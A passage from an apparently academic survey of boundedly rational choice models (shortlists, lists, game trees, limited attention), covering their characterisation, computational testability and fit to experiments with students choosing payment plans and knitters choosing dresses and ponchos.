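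A game tree can choose 4 from {1, 2, 4} and 1 from {1, 3, 4} if it pairs 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. From {1, 2, 4}, 1 eliminates 2 and then loses to 4 at the root. From {1, 3, 4}, 3 eliminates 4 and then loses to 1 at the root. The root needs only the linear order 2 ≻ 4 ≻ 1 ≻ 3, so this tree meets even Xu and Zhou's original requirements.

We can get the same function from the committee that chose between venues in two towns. Its majorities formed the four-cycle x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. If Ana and Bo, who both rank x₂ just above y₂, swap the two in their rankings, then y₂ beats x₂ and nothing else changes. The cycle at the root disappears, and a single consistent player could replace the committee there. The function is still not list-rational, because x₁ wins its cycle with the two y's and y₁ wins its cycle with the two x's, so each would have to come after the other in the list.

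Giarlotta and colleagues checked each case and found that, up to relabelling, row H is the only choice function on four options that a tree with linear orders can generate but a list cannot. No list generates row C either, but its tree needs the asymmetric root.

### Routes that leave the full menu open

Once we know which option wins each cycle of three, a tree determines the choice from all four options. The two cycles can have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of winners, and each combination appears exactly once among the nine functions with a tree. A route sometimes allows a second choice from the full menu. Rows D and E differ only on that menu, as do rows H and J, and rows K and L. In each pair, only the first function has a tree.

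No game tree generates row E. Since 2 is chosen from {1, 2, 4}, 2 must branch off before 1 and 4 separate. Since 1 is chosen from {1, 3, 4}, 1 must branch off before 3 and 4 separate. The tree must therefore be (2, (1, (3, 4))), in which 3 beats 4, 1 beats 3, and 1 beats 2. This tree gives 1 from the full set, as in row D, but the choice in row E is 2.

Row E also shows that a list of rationales sometimes has to contain more than three, as Giarlotta and colleagues point out. We can work out why from the menus in which an option loses to one that it beats in a pair, or wins even though a stronger option is available.

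- From {1, 2, 4}, the choice is 2, although 1 beats 2. So 4 must eliminate 1 before 1 can eliminate 2.
- From {1, 3, 4}, the choice is 1, although 4 beats 1. So 3 must eliminate 4 before 4 can eliminate 1.
- From the full set, 2 wins again, so 4 must survive long enough to eliminate 1. That is possible only if 2 eliminates 3 before 3 can eliminate 4.

The comparisons must therefore come in the order 2 over 3, 3 over 4, 4 over 1, and 1 over 2. No two can share a stage, since an option eliminated in a stage still eliminates others in that stage, so even with only four options, the procedure needs four rationales.

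### Shortlist methods and lists

Apesteguia and Ballester use the function c₁, from the earlier example, to show that some sequentially rationalisable choices are not rational shortlist methods. It chooses 4 from {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} but 3 from the full set. In pairs, 1 beats 3, 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 4, and 4 beats 1 and 2.

The simple list 1, 2, 3, 4 is enough to generate this function. From {1, 3, 4}, 1 beats 3 and then loses to 4. From the full set, 2 eliminates 1 before the search reaches 3, which then beats 2 and 4. So a left-to-right search can violate Expansion. It can also violate Weak WARP, since 3 beats 4 and is chosen from the full set, but 4 is chosen from {1, 3, 4}. After relabeling, c₁ is row D.

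Horan and Sprumont (2022), in *Two-stage majoritarian choice*, use a relabelled version of the same function to argue against committees voting through a list in order. They think a rule needs some consistency for members to regard it as legitimate, and they want to keep two parts of rationality, Expansion and Weak WARP. Their own rule also starts from majority votes between pairs and a fixed priority order, such as the order in which members put forward the proposals.

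1. Eliminate every proposal that loses a majority vote to an available proposal with higher priority.
2. Among those that remain, choose the one that beats all the others.

The second step always produces a winner. If two proposals are on the shortlist, the higher-priority one cannot have beaten the other, so the lower-priority one must win the vote between them. The committee therefore chooses the shortlisted proposal with the lowest priority. Since the rule applies two rationales in a fixed order, it satisfies Expansion and Weak WARP. With the majorities and priority order that Horan and Sprumont use against the list, the rule gives row C instead of row D.

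### Shortlist methods without a tree

Yildiz states that some list-rational choice functions are not rational shortlist methods, and vice versa. The same holds for game trees and shortlist methods. In the enumeration by Giarlotta and colleagues, rows B and D have trees but are not shortlist methods, and row L is a shortlist method without a tree.

Two rationales, applied in order, generate row L. The first ranks only neighbours in the chain 4 ≻₁ 1 ≻₁ 2 ≻₁ 3, and the second has 1 ≻₂ 3, 3 ≻₂ 4 and 2 ≻₂ 4. From the full set, the first rationale eliminates every option except 4, because each of the others loses to the option before it in the chain. No tree generates row L. The tree would have to be (3, (4, (1, 2))), because 4 is chosen from its cycle with 1 and 2, and 3 is chosen from its cycle with 1 and 4, but that tree gives 3 from the full set instead of 4.

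In this example we need the full menu to rule out a tree, because a tree can produce the choices from the menus of three. With five options, menus of three can be enough to rule one out. We can construct such an example using Horan and Sprumont's device with the priority order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The first rationale contains the comparisons won by the lower-numbered option, and the second contains the rest.

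- First rationale: 1 ≻₁ 3, 1 ≻₁ 5, 2 ≻₁ 4 and 4 ≻₁ 5.
- Second rationale: 2 ≻₂ 1, 3 ≻₂ 2, 4 ≻₂ 3, 5 ≻₂ 2, 4 ≻₂ 1 and 5 ≻₂ 3.

Each of the following menus is a cycle. If a tree generates the choices, the winner of each menu branches off from the other two, so those two must be on the same side of the root.

| Menu | Removed in the first stage | Choice | Same side of the root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
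| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 4 | 3 | 2 and 4 |
| {1, 2, 5} | 5 | 2 | 1 and 5 |
| {2, 4, 5} | 4 and 5 | 2 | 4 and 5 |

So 3 is on the same side of the root as 1, 1 as 5, 5 as 4, and 4 as 2. This puts all five options on one side and leaves the other empty, which is impossible. The argument depends only on the shape of the tree, so allowing cyclic relations at the nodes makes no difference.

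The first rationale here is not transitive, since 2 ≻₁ 4 and 4 ≻₁ 5 but 5 beats 2. That might suggest that Au and Kawai's stricter version of the model, with a transitive first rationale and a linear order second, would always fit a tree. It does not. Let the first rationale be 3 ≻₁ 5, 1 ≻₁ 5, 1 ≻₁ 4 and 2 ≻₁ 4, and let the second be 5 ≻₂ 4 ≻₂ 3 ≻₂ 2 ≻₂ 1. The choices from four cycles again connect all the options:

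- 4 wins from {3, 4, 5}, so 3 and 5 stay together;
- 2 wins from {1, 2, 5}, so 1 and 5 stay together;
- 3 wins from {1, 3, 4}, so 1 and 4 stay together;
- 3 wins from {2, 3, 4}, so 2 and 4 stay together.

This example also limits the equivalence Yildiz proposes between the stricter model and a two-player game. In the game, a leader picks a group of options, and a follower then picks one option from it. The market-entry game has this form, with staying out as one group and the incumbent's two replies as the other. The equivalence holds when the first rationale divides the options into separate chains, because each chain can then be a group. In the example, 1 eliminates both 4 and 5, which do not eliminate each other, so the chains overlap. Option 1 would need two end points, but it can have only one in the game.

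### Passing over the option that beats all the others

In all the ordered-search models, a person never rejects an option that beats every other option on the menu, so these models exclude both the middle and the bottom type. Trees can allow such a rejection only if they repeat options, as in Bossert and Sprumont's theorem.

Several other models do allow these choices. In them, a person also narrows down a menu before choosing, but whether an option is removed depends on more than a comparison with one other option.

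In the categorise-then-choose model, which Manzini and Mariotti introduced in 2012, a whole category of options can eliminate another category. Luce and Raiffa's diner, who prefers salmon to steak until frog's legs appear on the menu, fits this model. Steak and frog's legs together form a French menu that rules out salmon, though neither dish does so alone. From all three dishes, he therefore removes salmon and then picks steak over frog's legs. From either pair that contains salmon, he picks salmon.

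Giarlotta and colleagues note that Weak WARP alone characterises this model and two others. One is Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni's theory of rationalization, in which a person rejects options that fail some psychological constraint, for example because she cannot justify them to herself. The other is a model by Lleras, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay in which large menus overwhelm her. Someone who sees only her choices could not tell which of the three models produced them. Dropping Expansion while keeping Weak WARP is therefore enough to allow the diner's choices.

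Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay's model of limited attention also allows the diner's choices but explains them differently. The person has one ranking but considers only the options she notices. As Giarlotta and colleagues define the model, removing an option she has not noticed must not change which options she notices. Two explanations of the diner's choices meet this requirement.

- He ranks steak first but overlooks it when the only alternative is salmon. Frog's legs on the menu draw his attention to it.
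- He ranks salmon first but overlooks it on the longer menu.

The only comparison common to both is that he ranks steak above frog's legs. Removing frog's legs changes his choice from steak to salmon, so he must have noticed them when he chose steak. His choices do not show whether he would be better off with steak or salmon.

### Rejecting only the worst

A person who eliminates options by comparing them in pairs may pass over an option that beats all the others, depending on how harsh the elimination is. In *Choice by Rejection*, Bhardwaj and Manocha (2021) study a milder version of the two-stage procedure. In the first stage, the person removes an option only if another available option outranks it and it outranks no available option itself. In the second, she picks the best of the rest. The first-stage ranking must be transitive but may be incomplete.

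In their example, a hiring committee considers four applicants. On publications, it ranks applicant 1 above 2 and 2 above 3. It cannot compare applicant 4's publications with the others' because applicant 4 works in another field. The committee's overall ranking, which also takes interviews and teaching into account, is 2 ≻ 4 ≻ 1 ≻ 3.

| Applicants | Rejected on publications | Hired |
| --- | --- | --- |
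| {1, 2} | 2 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 2 |
| {2, 4} | none | 2 |
| {1, 2, 4} | 2 | 4 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 3 | 2 |

Applicant 1 beats both 2 and 3 in pairs, but the committee hires 2 when all three apply. Applicant 2 escapes rejection only because 3, who is weaker still, has also applied. In a rational shortlist method, 1 would have eliminated 2 whether or not 3 had applied. Shortlists, trees and routes all forbid this pattern because they eliminate every outranked option. Bhardwaj and Manocha prove that even under the milder rule, an option that loses to all the others is never chosen, so the bottom type remains impossible.

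The committee also breaks Weak WARP. It prefers 2 to 4, switches to 4 when 1 applies, and switches back to 2 when 3 also applies. Bhardwaj and Manocha call this a double reversal. They show that their model allows at most two reversals between any pair of options as the menu grows, whereas Weak WARP allows only one.

### The models side by side

The table shows which properties always hold in each model and which can fail. A "top" option beats every other option in the menu in pairwise choice, and a "bottom" option loses to every other.

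| Model | Cycles in pairs | Expansion | Weak WARP | Can reject a top option | Can choose a bottom option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | no | holds | holds | no | no |
| Status quo | yes | holds | holds | no | no |
| Rational shortlist method | yes | holds | holds | no | no |
| List-rational | yes | can fail | can fail | no | no |
| Game tree | yes | can fail | can fail | no | no |
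| Sequentially rationalisable | yes | can fail | can fail | no | no |
| Categorise then choose | yes | can fail | holds | yes | yes |
| Limited attention | yes | can fail | can fail | yes | yes |
| Choice by rejection | yes | can fail | can fail | yes | no |

Neither Expansion nor Weak WARP implies the other. Row B satisfies Expansion but not Weak WARP, and row E satisfies Weak WARP but not Expansion. But these properties cannot distinguish lists, trees and general routes. For that, we have to consider the choices from several menus together, as with the two cycles of three.

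Categorise-then-choose cannot produce row B, which a list alone can produce. Limited attention covers every list-rational function, according to Yildiz, but not every shortlist method. For example, suppose the first rationale is 5 ≻₁ 1, 1 ≻₁ 4 and 2 ≻₁ 3, and the second is 3 ≻₂ 4 ≻₂ 1 ≻₂ 2 ≻₂ 5. From {1, 2, 3} the choice is 1, and without 2 it is 3. Under limited attention, the person must have noticed 2 and ranked 1 above it. From {1, 2, 4, 5} the choice is 2, and without 1 it is 4, so she must also rank 2 above 1, which contradicts the first ranking.

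Allowing a person to pass over the option that beats all the others makes a model much more permissive. On three options, categorise-then-choose and limited attention generate all 24 choice functions, while choice by rejection generates 18. Of the 864 types of choice function on four options, Giarlotta and colleagues count 304 that satisfy Weak WARP and 324 that fit limited attention. Routes generate only 15 of the 864.

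## How the models are tested and how well they fit human choices

To judge how well a model fits people's choices, we need to know how often it would fit random ones. With four options and a random pick from every menu, a route would fit the choices 1.7% of the time and limited attention would fit them 37.5% of the time.

### Why each model's share shrinks to nothing

Giarlotta and colleagues prove that the share of all possible choice functions that a model can generate tends to zero as the number of options grows. This holds for all the ordered-search models in the chain from rational to sequentially rationalisable choice, as well as for rational shortlist methods, categorise-then-choose and limited attention.

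- It excludes at least one choice function on some finite set.
- Smaller sets inherit it. If the model generates someone's choices from X, it also generates her choices from the menus inside any part of X. With a route, for example, we keep the pairs that lie in that part and leave them in the same order.

On three options, routes generate 12 of the 24 choice functions. If a route fits someone's choices from every menu of six options, it must also fit her choices within {1, 2, 3} and within {4, 5, 6}. These two blocks have no menu in common, so the two requirements are independent, and routes generate at most a quarter of all choice functions on six options. With p separate blocks of three options, the share is at most (1/2)ᵖ, which tends to zero as p grows.

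Two blocks can also share a single option, because they still have no menu of two or more options in common and the requirements remain independent. Six options contain four such blocks, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6}, which lowers the bound from a quarter to one sixteenth.

Giarlotta and colleagues base their estimates on blocks of four options. They arrange 16 options in a four-by-four grid and take the rows, the columns and 12 other blocks that each contain one option from every row and column. No two of these 20 blocks share more than one option, so a model that generates q of the 864 types of choice function on four options generates at most a fraction (q/864)²⁰ of the choice functions on 16.

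| Model | Types out of 864 | Share on 4 options | Upper bound, 16 options | Upper bound, 28 options | Upper bound, 44 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status quo | 6 | 0.7% | 10⁻⁴³ | 10⁻¹²³ | 10⁻³⁰⁴ |
| List-rational | 10 | 1.2% | 10⁻³⁸ | 10⁻¹¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁷³ |
| Game tree (linear orders) | 11 | 1.3% | 10⁻³⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰⁸ | 10⁻²⁶⁷ |
| Rational shortlist method | 11 | 1.3% | 10⁻³⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰⁸ | 10⁻²⁶⁷ |
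| Sequentially rationalisable | 15 | 1.7% | 10⁻³⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻²⁴⁸ |
| Weak WARP alone | 304 | 35.2% | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻⁶³ |
| Limited attention | 324 | 37.5% | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁶⁰ |

The bounds are very loose. Sixteen options form 120 pairs, so there are fewer than 10²³⁵ combinations of a route and a set of pairwise winners. There are more than 10⁵⁸⁰⁰⁰ choice functions, so the true share that routes can generate is below 10⁻⁵⁷⁰⁰⁰. The bound of 10⁻³⁵ is much higher mostly because the blocks use so little of the data. The share on four options is a better guide to how the models differ, and it is also the one that matters for experiments, which rarely use more than five options.

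Giarlotta and colleagues see their result as favorable for testing, because random choices would almost never fit any of these models. But their calculation assumes that we see a choice from every menu, which they note is rare in practice. A model can be much easier to fit when we see choices from only some menus.

### Which models a computer can test quickly

Reducibility gives a quick test for routes when the data include a choice from every menu, but not when the data are incomplete. A problem is polynomial if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data, here the number of options and observed menus. Most researchers believe that NP-complete problems have no such method, and Apesteguia and Ballester point out that a method of this kind for one of them would give one for all.

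Demuynck classified several models this way in *The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior* (2011). The result for two rationales comes from Demuynck's earlier working paper, *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior* (2010).

| Model | Difficulty when the data may cover any collection of menus |
| --- | --- |
| Masatlioglu and Ok's status quo model | Polynomial |
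| Two rationales in a fixed order | Polynomial, if we check only the observed menus |
| Three or more rationales in a fixed order | NP-complete |
| Xu and Zhou's game trees | NP-complete |
| Two or more rankings, any of which may apply to a menu | NP-complete |

Demuynck shows that three rationales are hard to find by translating an NP-complete logic puzzle into choices. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The goal is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause.

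The translation gives each variable two options, one for "true" and one for "false", and adds three more options, v₁, v₂ and q. In pairs, q beats v₁ and v₂, v₁ and v₂ beat all the variables' options, and the variables' options beat q. Choices from menus of four force v₂ to eliminate exactly one of each variable's two options before that option can eliminate q. The option that v₂ leaves in place gives the variable's value.

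Each clause becomes a menu containing v₂, q and the three options that the clause mentions, and v₂ is the observed choice from that menu. Since q beats v₂, v₂ can be chosen only if one of the three options eliminates q first, which means that at least one part of the clause is true. Anyone who could quickly find rationales that fit such data could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

The problem stays hard if the rationales must be acyclic or transitive, and even if the data include every pair. The argument also works for a list of any length, so deciding whether some route fits an incomplete set of choices is just as hard.

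These results concern the worst case as the data grow, so small experiments may still be manageable. With four options, there are about 630 million ways to combine a ranking with the sets of options a person might notice. Akgün and Gerasimou use constraint programming instead of trying them one by one. This technique draws logical conclusions from each choice to rule out large groups of candidates at once. For example, if 1 is chosen from {1, 2, 3}, every first rationale that ranks 2 or 3 above 1 can be ruled out. Their analysis of several hundred people's choices took a few hours on a laptop.

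### Choices that fit until someone fills in the gaps

Incomplete data also make it easy to test a model incorrectly. The model describes what a person would choose from every menu, including those we did not observe, so the observed choices are consistent with it only if we can extend them to a full choice function that the model generates. In *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2021) found that several earlier tests checked only whether the model's parameters could reproduce the observed choices.

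For a single ranking, the two questions have the same answer, because a ranking that fits the observed choices also determines all the others. With two rationales, the answers can differ.

| Menu | {2, 4} | {1, 2, 4} | {3, 5} | {2, 3, 5} | {1, 6} | {1, 3, 6} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

These choices satisfy Expansion and Weak WARP, and two asymmetric rationales reproduce all of them. The first is the cycle 1 ≻₁ 2 ≻₁ 3 ≻₁ 1, and the second is the cycle 2 ≻₂ 4 ≻₂ 1 ≻₂ 6 ≻₂ 3 ≻₂ 5 ≻₂ 2.

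No rational shortlist method gives these six choices, because no choice from {1, 2, 3} would be consistent with them. If she chose 1 from that menu, then since she also picks 1 from {1, 6}, Expansion would make 1 her choice from {1, 2, 3, 6}. Weak WARP would then rule out her actual choice of 6 from {1, 3, 6}. Similar arguments rule out 2 and 3. The two rationales seem to work only because she hasn't been offered {1, 2, 3}, where the first rationale would eliminate every option.

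De Clippel and Rozen prove that even shortlisting is NP-hard to test when the test must also account for unobserved menus. NP-hard means at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Demuynck's polynomial result for two rationales doesn't contradict this, because its proof relies on a condition from Manzini and Mariotti that, as de Clippel and Rozen point out, concerns only the observed menus. Limited attention is also NP-hard to test.

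Shortlisting becomes easy to test again if the data include every pair and every menu of three in which the pairwise choices form a cycle. If a larger menu contains an option x that beats the chosen option in a pairwise choice, then something on that menu must eliminate x in the first stage. The eliminating option cannot have been available when x was chosen from another observed menu, so each such case leaves only a few options that could eliminate x.

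We then try to order all the options so that every x comes after at least one of its possible eliminators. We start with an option that needs no eliminator, cross off the requirements it satisfies, and look for the next. If we get stuck, no pair of rationales fits. De Clippel and Rozen show that we can take any suitable option at each step and never have to backtrack. Ten options have 45 pairs and at most 40 cycles of three, so an experimenter could collect the necessary choices without asking about all 1,013 menus.

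### Students choosing payment plans

Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *Categorize Then Choose*, tested their shortlisting model on students at the University of Trento. They wanted a choice from every menu, so they used only four options at a time. Each option was a plan for receiving €48 in instalments over nine months. In one set the plans had two instalments.

| Plan | After three months | After nine months |
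| --- | --- | --- |
| Increasing | €16 | €32 |
| Decreasing | €32 | €16 |
| Constant | €24 | €24 |
| Jump | €8 | €40 |

The other set had four similar plans with three instalments. Each student chose from 22 menus, 11 from each set, in random order. For 102 students, the computer drew one menu at the end and they received the plan they had picked from it. Another 56 got only a €5 fee, and their choices were hypothetical. A student counted as fitting a model only if her choices from both sets fitted it.

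| Behaviour | Paid (102) | Unpaid (56) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise choices contain a cycle | 17 (16.7%) | 4 (7.1%) |
| Rejected a plan that beat all the others on the menu | 51 (50.0%) | 22 (39.3%) |
| Violated Weak WARP | 29 (28.4%) | 8 (14.3%) |
| Fits a single ranking | 48 (47.1%) | 34 (60.7%) |
| Fits a rational shortlist method | 51 (50.0%) | 34 (60.7%) |
| Fits categorise-then-choose | 73 (71.6%) | 48 (85.7%) |

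Shortlisting explained the choices of only three paid students who were not already rational, and of no such unpaid students. The model had been attractive because it could explain cycles, but far more students than had cycles rejected a plan that they had picked over each of its rivals in pairs, which no shortlist allows. Of the 17 paid students with a cycle, 14 did this as well.

The unpaid students were more consistent than the paid ones. Manzini and Mariotti had expected this, because people who are only saying what they would do may take more care not to contradict themselves. But about two in five of the unpaid students still made choices that didn't fit a single ranking, so real payments alone don't explain the inconsistency.

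Categorise-then-choose did much better, because it allows someone to pass over an option in a larger set even if they choose it over each of the others in pairs. But the other models that Weak WARP characterises fit just as many students, so the experiment cannot show that anyone was sorting plans into categories.

### Subtracting what a model would fit by luck

Categorise-then-choose also permits far more choice functions than shortlisting, so some of its better fit could be due to chance. To allow for this, Manzini and Mariotti use a score that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, the **hit rate** minus the **area**. The hit rate is the share of people the model fits, and the area is the share of all possible choice patterns it permits. A model that permits every pattern has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores zero.

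Each student produced two choice functions, so a model's area is the square of the share of choice functions on four options that satisfy it. In their 2008 version, Manzini and Mariotti report an area of 18.9% for Weak WARP, but the correct figure is 12.4%. A multiplication error led them to count 9,024 choice functions that satisfy Weak WARP. Their own cases add up to 7,296, which agrees with the 304 types that Giarlotta and colleagues found.

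| Model | Area | Score, paid | Score, unpaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single ranking | below 0.001% | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Rational shortlist method | 0.02% | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Categorise-then-choose | 12.4% | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The correction raises the scores of categorise-then-choose from 0.53 and 0.67. This strengthens Manzini and Mariotti's conclusion that the model does best, since it means the model's lead is not only the result of permitting more patterns of choice.

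### Knitters choosing dresses and ponchos

Akgün and Gerasimou (July 2026) analysed two online experiments that Paola Manzini ran with members of Ravelry, a social network for people who knit and crochet. In the first, participants, most of them older women, chose among four knitted dresses and faced all 11 possible menus. In the second, participants chose among five knitted ponchos and faced 16 of the 26 possible menus, all except those with three ponchos. Every participant received a knitting pattern, and some, drawn at random, also received yarn to knit it.

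Of the 277 people with complete answers about dresses, 195 (70.4%) chose exactly as a single ranking predicts. For ponchos, 169 of 336 (50.3%) did. Akgün and Gerasimou then tested their three versions of shortlisting and two models of attention on the remaining 82 and 167 people. The attention models are limited attention and the overwhelming-choice model of Lleras and colleagues, in which someone who notices an option on a long menu also notices it on any shorter one.

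The estimate of each model's area comes from a simulation of 10,000 people who chose at random from the same menus. The reported results include Selten's difference score and the ratio of hit rate to area.

| Model | Hit rate | Area | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Dresses (82 people)** | | | | |
| Shortlisting, asymmetric | 4.9% | 1.19% | 0.037 | 4.1 |
| Shortlisting, acyclic | 4.9% | 1.19% | 0.037 | 4.1 |
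| Shortlisting, transitive | 4.9% | 0.77% | 0.041 | 6.3 |
| Overwhelming choice | 62.2% | 34.7% | 0.275 | 1.8 |
| Limited attention | 91.5% | 36.9% | 0.546 | 2.5 |
| **Ponchos (167 people)** | | | | |
| Shortlisting, asymmetric | 9.6% | 0.30% | 0.093 | 31.9 |
| Shortlisting, acyclic | 9.6% | 0.27% | 0.093 | 35.5 |
| Shortlisting, transitive | 9.0% | 0.16% | 0.088 | 56.1 |
| Overwhelming choice | 62.3% | 20.9% | 0.413 | 3.0 |
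| Limited attention | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |

The ranking of the models depends on the measure. By the difference, limited attention does best for dresses and overwhelming choice does best for ponchos. By the ratio, shortlisting with transitive rationales ranks first in both experiments. A model that fits very few people can have a high ratio if it fits even fewer random choosers. In the dress experiment, shortlisting fits four people, when about one would be expected by chance. The poncho result is more convincing because shortlisting fits 16 people, when about 0.5 would be expected by chance.

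These hit rates leave out everyone whose choices fit a single ranking, although all the models fit those people too. With them included, the difference scores for dresses become 0.71 for shortlisting, 0.70 for a single ranking, 0.61 for limited attention and 0.54 for overwhelming choice. This reverses the earlier order, because the score still subtracts the attention models' large areas in full, while those models gain relatively few extra people. For ponchos, overwhelming choice still leads with 0.60, ahead of shortlisting with 0.55 and a single ranking with 0.50.

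Both calculations are valid. Counting only inconsistent people is better for learning what those people are doing, while counting everybody, as Manzini and Mariotti did with their students, is better for finding one model for everybody. The students' results for shortlisting look much the same when we count only the inconsistent students. Shortlisting fitted three of the 54 paid students who did not follow a single ranking, or 5.6%.

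### How limited attention came to fit everyone

Limited attention's perfect score in the poncho experiment is not evidence for the model, since the model also fitted all 10,000 random choosers. Akgün and Gerasimou attribute this to the experiment having left out the ten menus of three options, which leaves a lot of freedom in deciding what a person noticed. Their test seems to have the problem that De Clippel and Rozen identified, because the model requires that removing an unnoticed option never changes what a person notices, but Akgün and Gerasimou impose this only at the menus that participants saw.

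Suppose someone makes these five choices:

- 1 from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5};
- 2 from {2, 3, 4, 5};
- 4 from {1, 2, 4, 5};
- 3 from {1, 2, 3, 5};
- 5 from {3, 5}.

Removing 3 or 4 from the full set changes her choice, so she must have noticed both there and ranked 1 above them. She picks 4 from {1, 2, 4, 5}, so she cannot have noticed 1 there and would still pick 4 from {2, 4, 5}. Removing 3 from {2, 3, 4, 5} would therefore change her choice from 2 to 4, so she must have noticed 3 there and ranked 2 above it.

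Both 1 and 2 rank above 3. Since she picks 3 from {1, 2, 3, 5}, she noticed neither of them, and removing both should not change her choice. She should then pick 3 from {3, 5}, but she picks 5, so no way of filling in her unobserved choices fits limited attention.

The contradiction depends on what she notices in menus of three, such as {2, 3, 5}. If we impose no condition on those menus, we can fit her choices from {1, 2, 3, 5} and {3, 5} separately. A test that required a completion would have rejected some random choosers and perhaps some of the 167 knitters, but we can't tell how many from the published figures.

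The dress results do not have this problem, because participants saw every menu. Shortlisting with acyclic rationales also avoids it in the poncho experiment. The first rationale always leaves at least one option. Participants chose from every pair, so the second rationale must rank any two options that the first does not. It therefore ranks all the remaining options against each other, and because it is acyclic, exactly one is at the top. So the 16 people whom this model fits do fit a rational shortlist method.

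### A shortlist or a single ranking with a few slips

Of the 82 inconsistent knitters in the dress experiment, 56 would be consistent with a single ranking if one of their choices were changed. Shortlisting, which adds a second rationale, fits 57 with one choice changed, only one person more.

For ponchos, 133 of the 167 were within two changes of a single ranking. To check whether such near misses could be luck, Akgün and Gerasimou kept only those that would be rare among random choosers. These 56 and 133 people passed the check, and so did everyone whom shortlisting fitted exactly. None of the fits for the two attention models passed. Akgün and Gerasimou doubt that there is a general answer to whether to treat such people as following a more complicated procedure or as following one ranking and sometimes making mistakes. Welfare conclusions are at least clearer under the single-ranking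 account, because it usually identifies one ranking, whereas several pairs of rationales can fit the same person.

Random mistakes could produce even the few exact fits for shortlisting. Suppose someone ranks the dresses 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 but makes a mistake on one of the 11 menus, and the mistake is equally likely to occur on any of them.

- If she picks 4 from {3, 4}, she still looks rational, with 3 and 4 swapped in her ranking.
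- If she picks 4 from {1, 4} or from {2, 4}, her choices contain a cycle and fit a rational shortlist method.
- If she slips on any of the other eight menus, she rejects a dress that beats all the others on some menu, and no shortlist fits.

So two out of ten slips that make her look inconsistent would also make her appear to use a shortlist. If the 56 people who were one choice away from a ranking had each made one such slip, about 11 would have fitted shortlisting. Only four of the 82 did. Slips may well be more common on longer menus, which would lower the expected number. In any case, four exact fits are no evidence that anyone was applying two criteria.

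### Routes and game trees

No direct test of routes or game trees on human choices appears to have been published, but we can work out how many of the Trento students routes fit. A route never rejects an option that beats all the others on the menu. Of the 102 paid students, 51 rejected such an option at least once, so routes can fit at most the other 51. They also fit all 51 students whom a rational shortlist method fits. Routes therefore fit exactly 51 of the paid students and, by the same reasoning, exactly 34 of the 56 unpaid ones.

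Game trees fit between 48 and 51 of the paid students, because they fit every student whose choices follow a single ranking and none whom routes fail to fit. They fit exactly 34 of the unpaid students. The same bounds hold for lists and for status quo choice, so these models differ on at most three students in this experiment.

The dress data could provide another test. They cover every menu that can be formed from four options, and on such menus routes generate 96 choice functions that no pair of rationales can generate. All 96 contain a pairwise cycle through all four options, so only people with such a cycle would need to be checked. To make routes easier to distinguish from pairs of rationales, an experimenter could choose options that are likely to produce cycles, such as homes that differ slightly in price but more noticeably in quality, and then ask about every menu.
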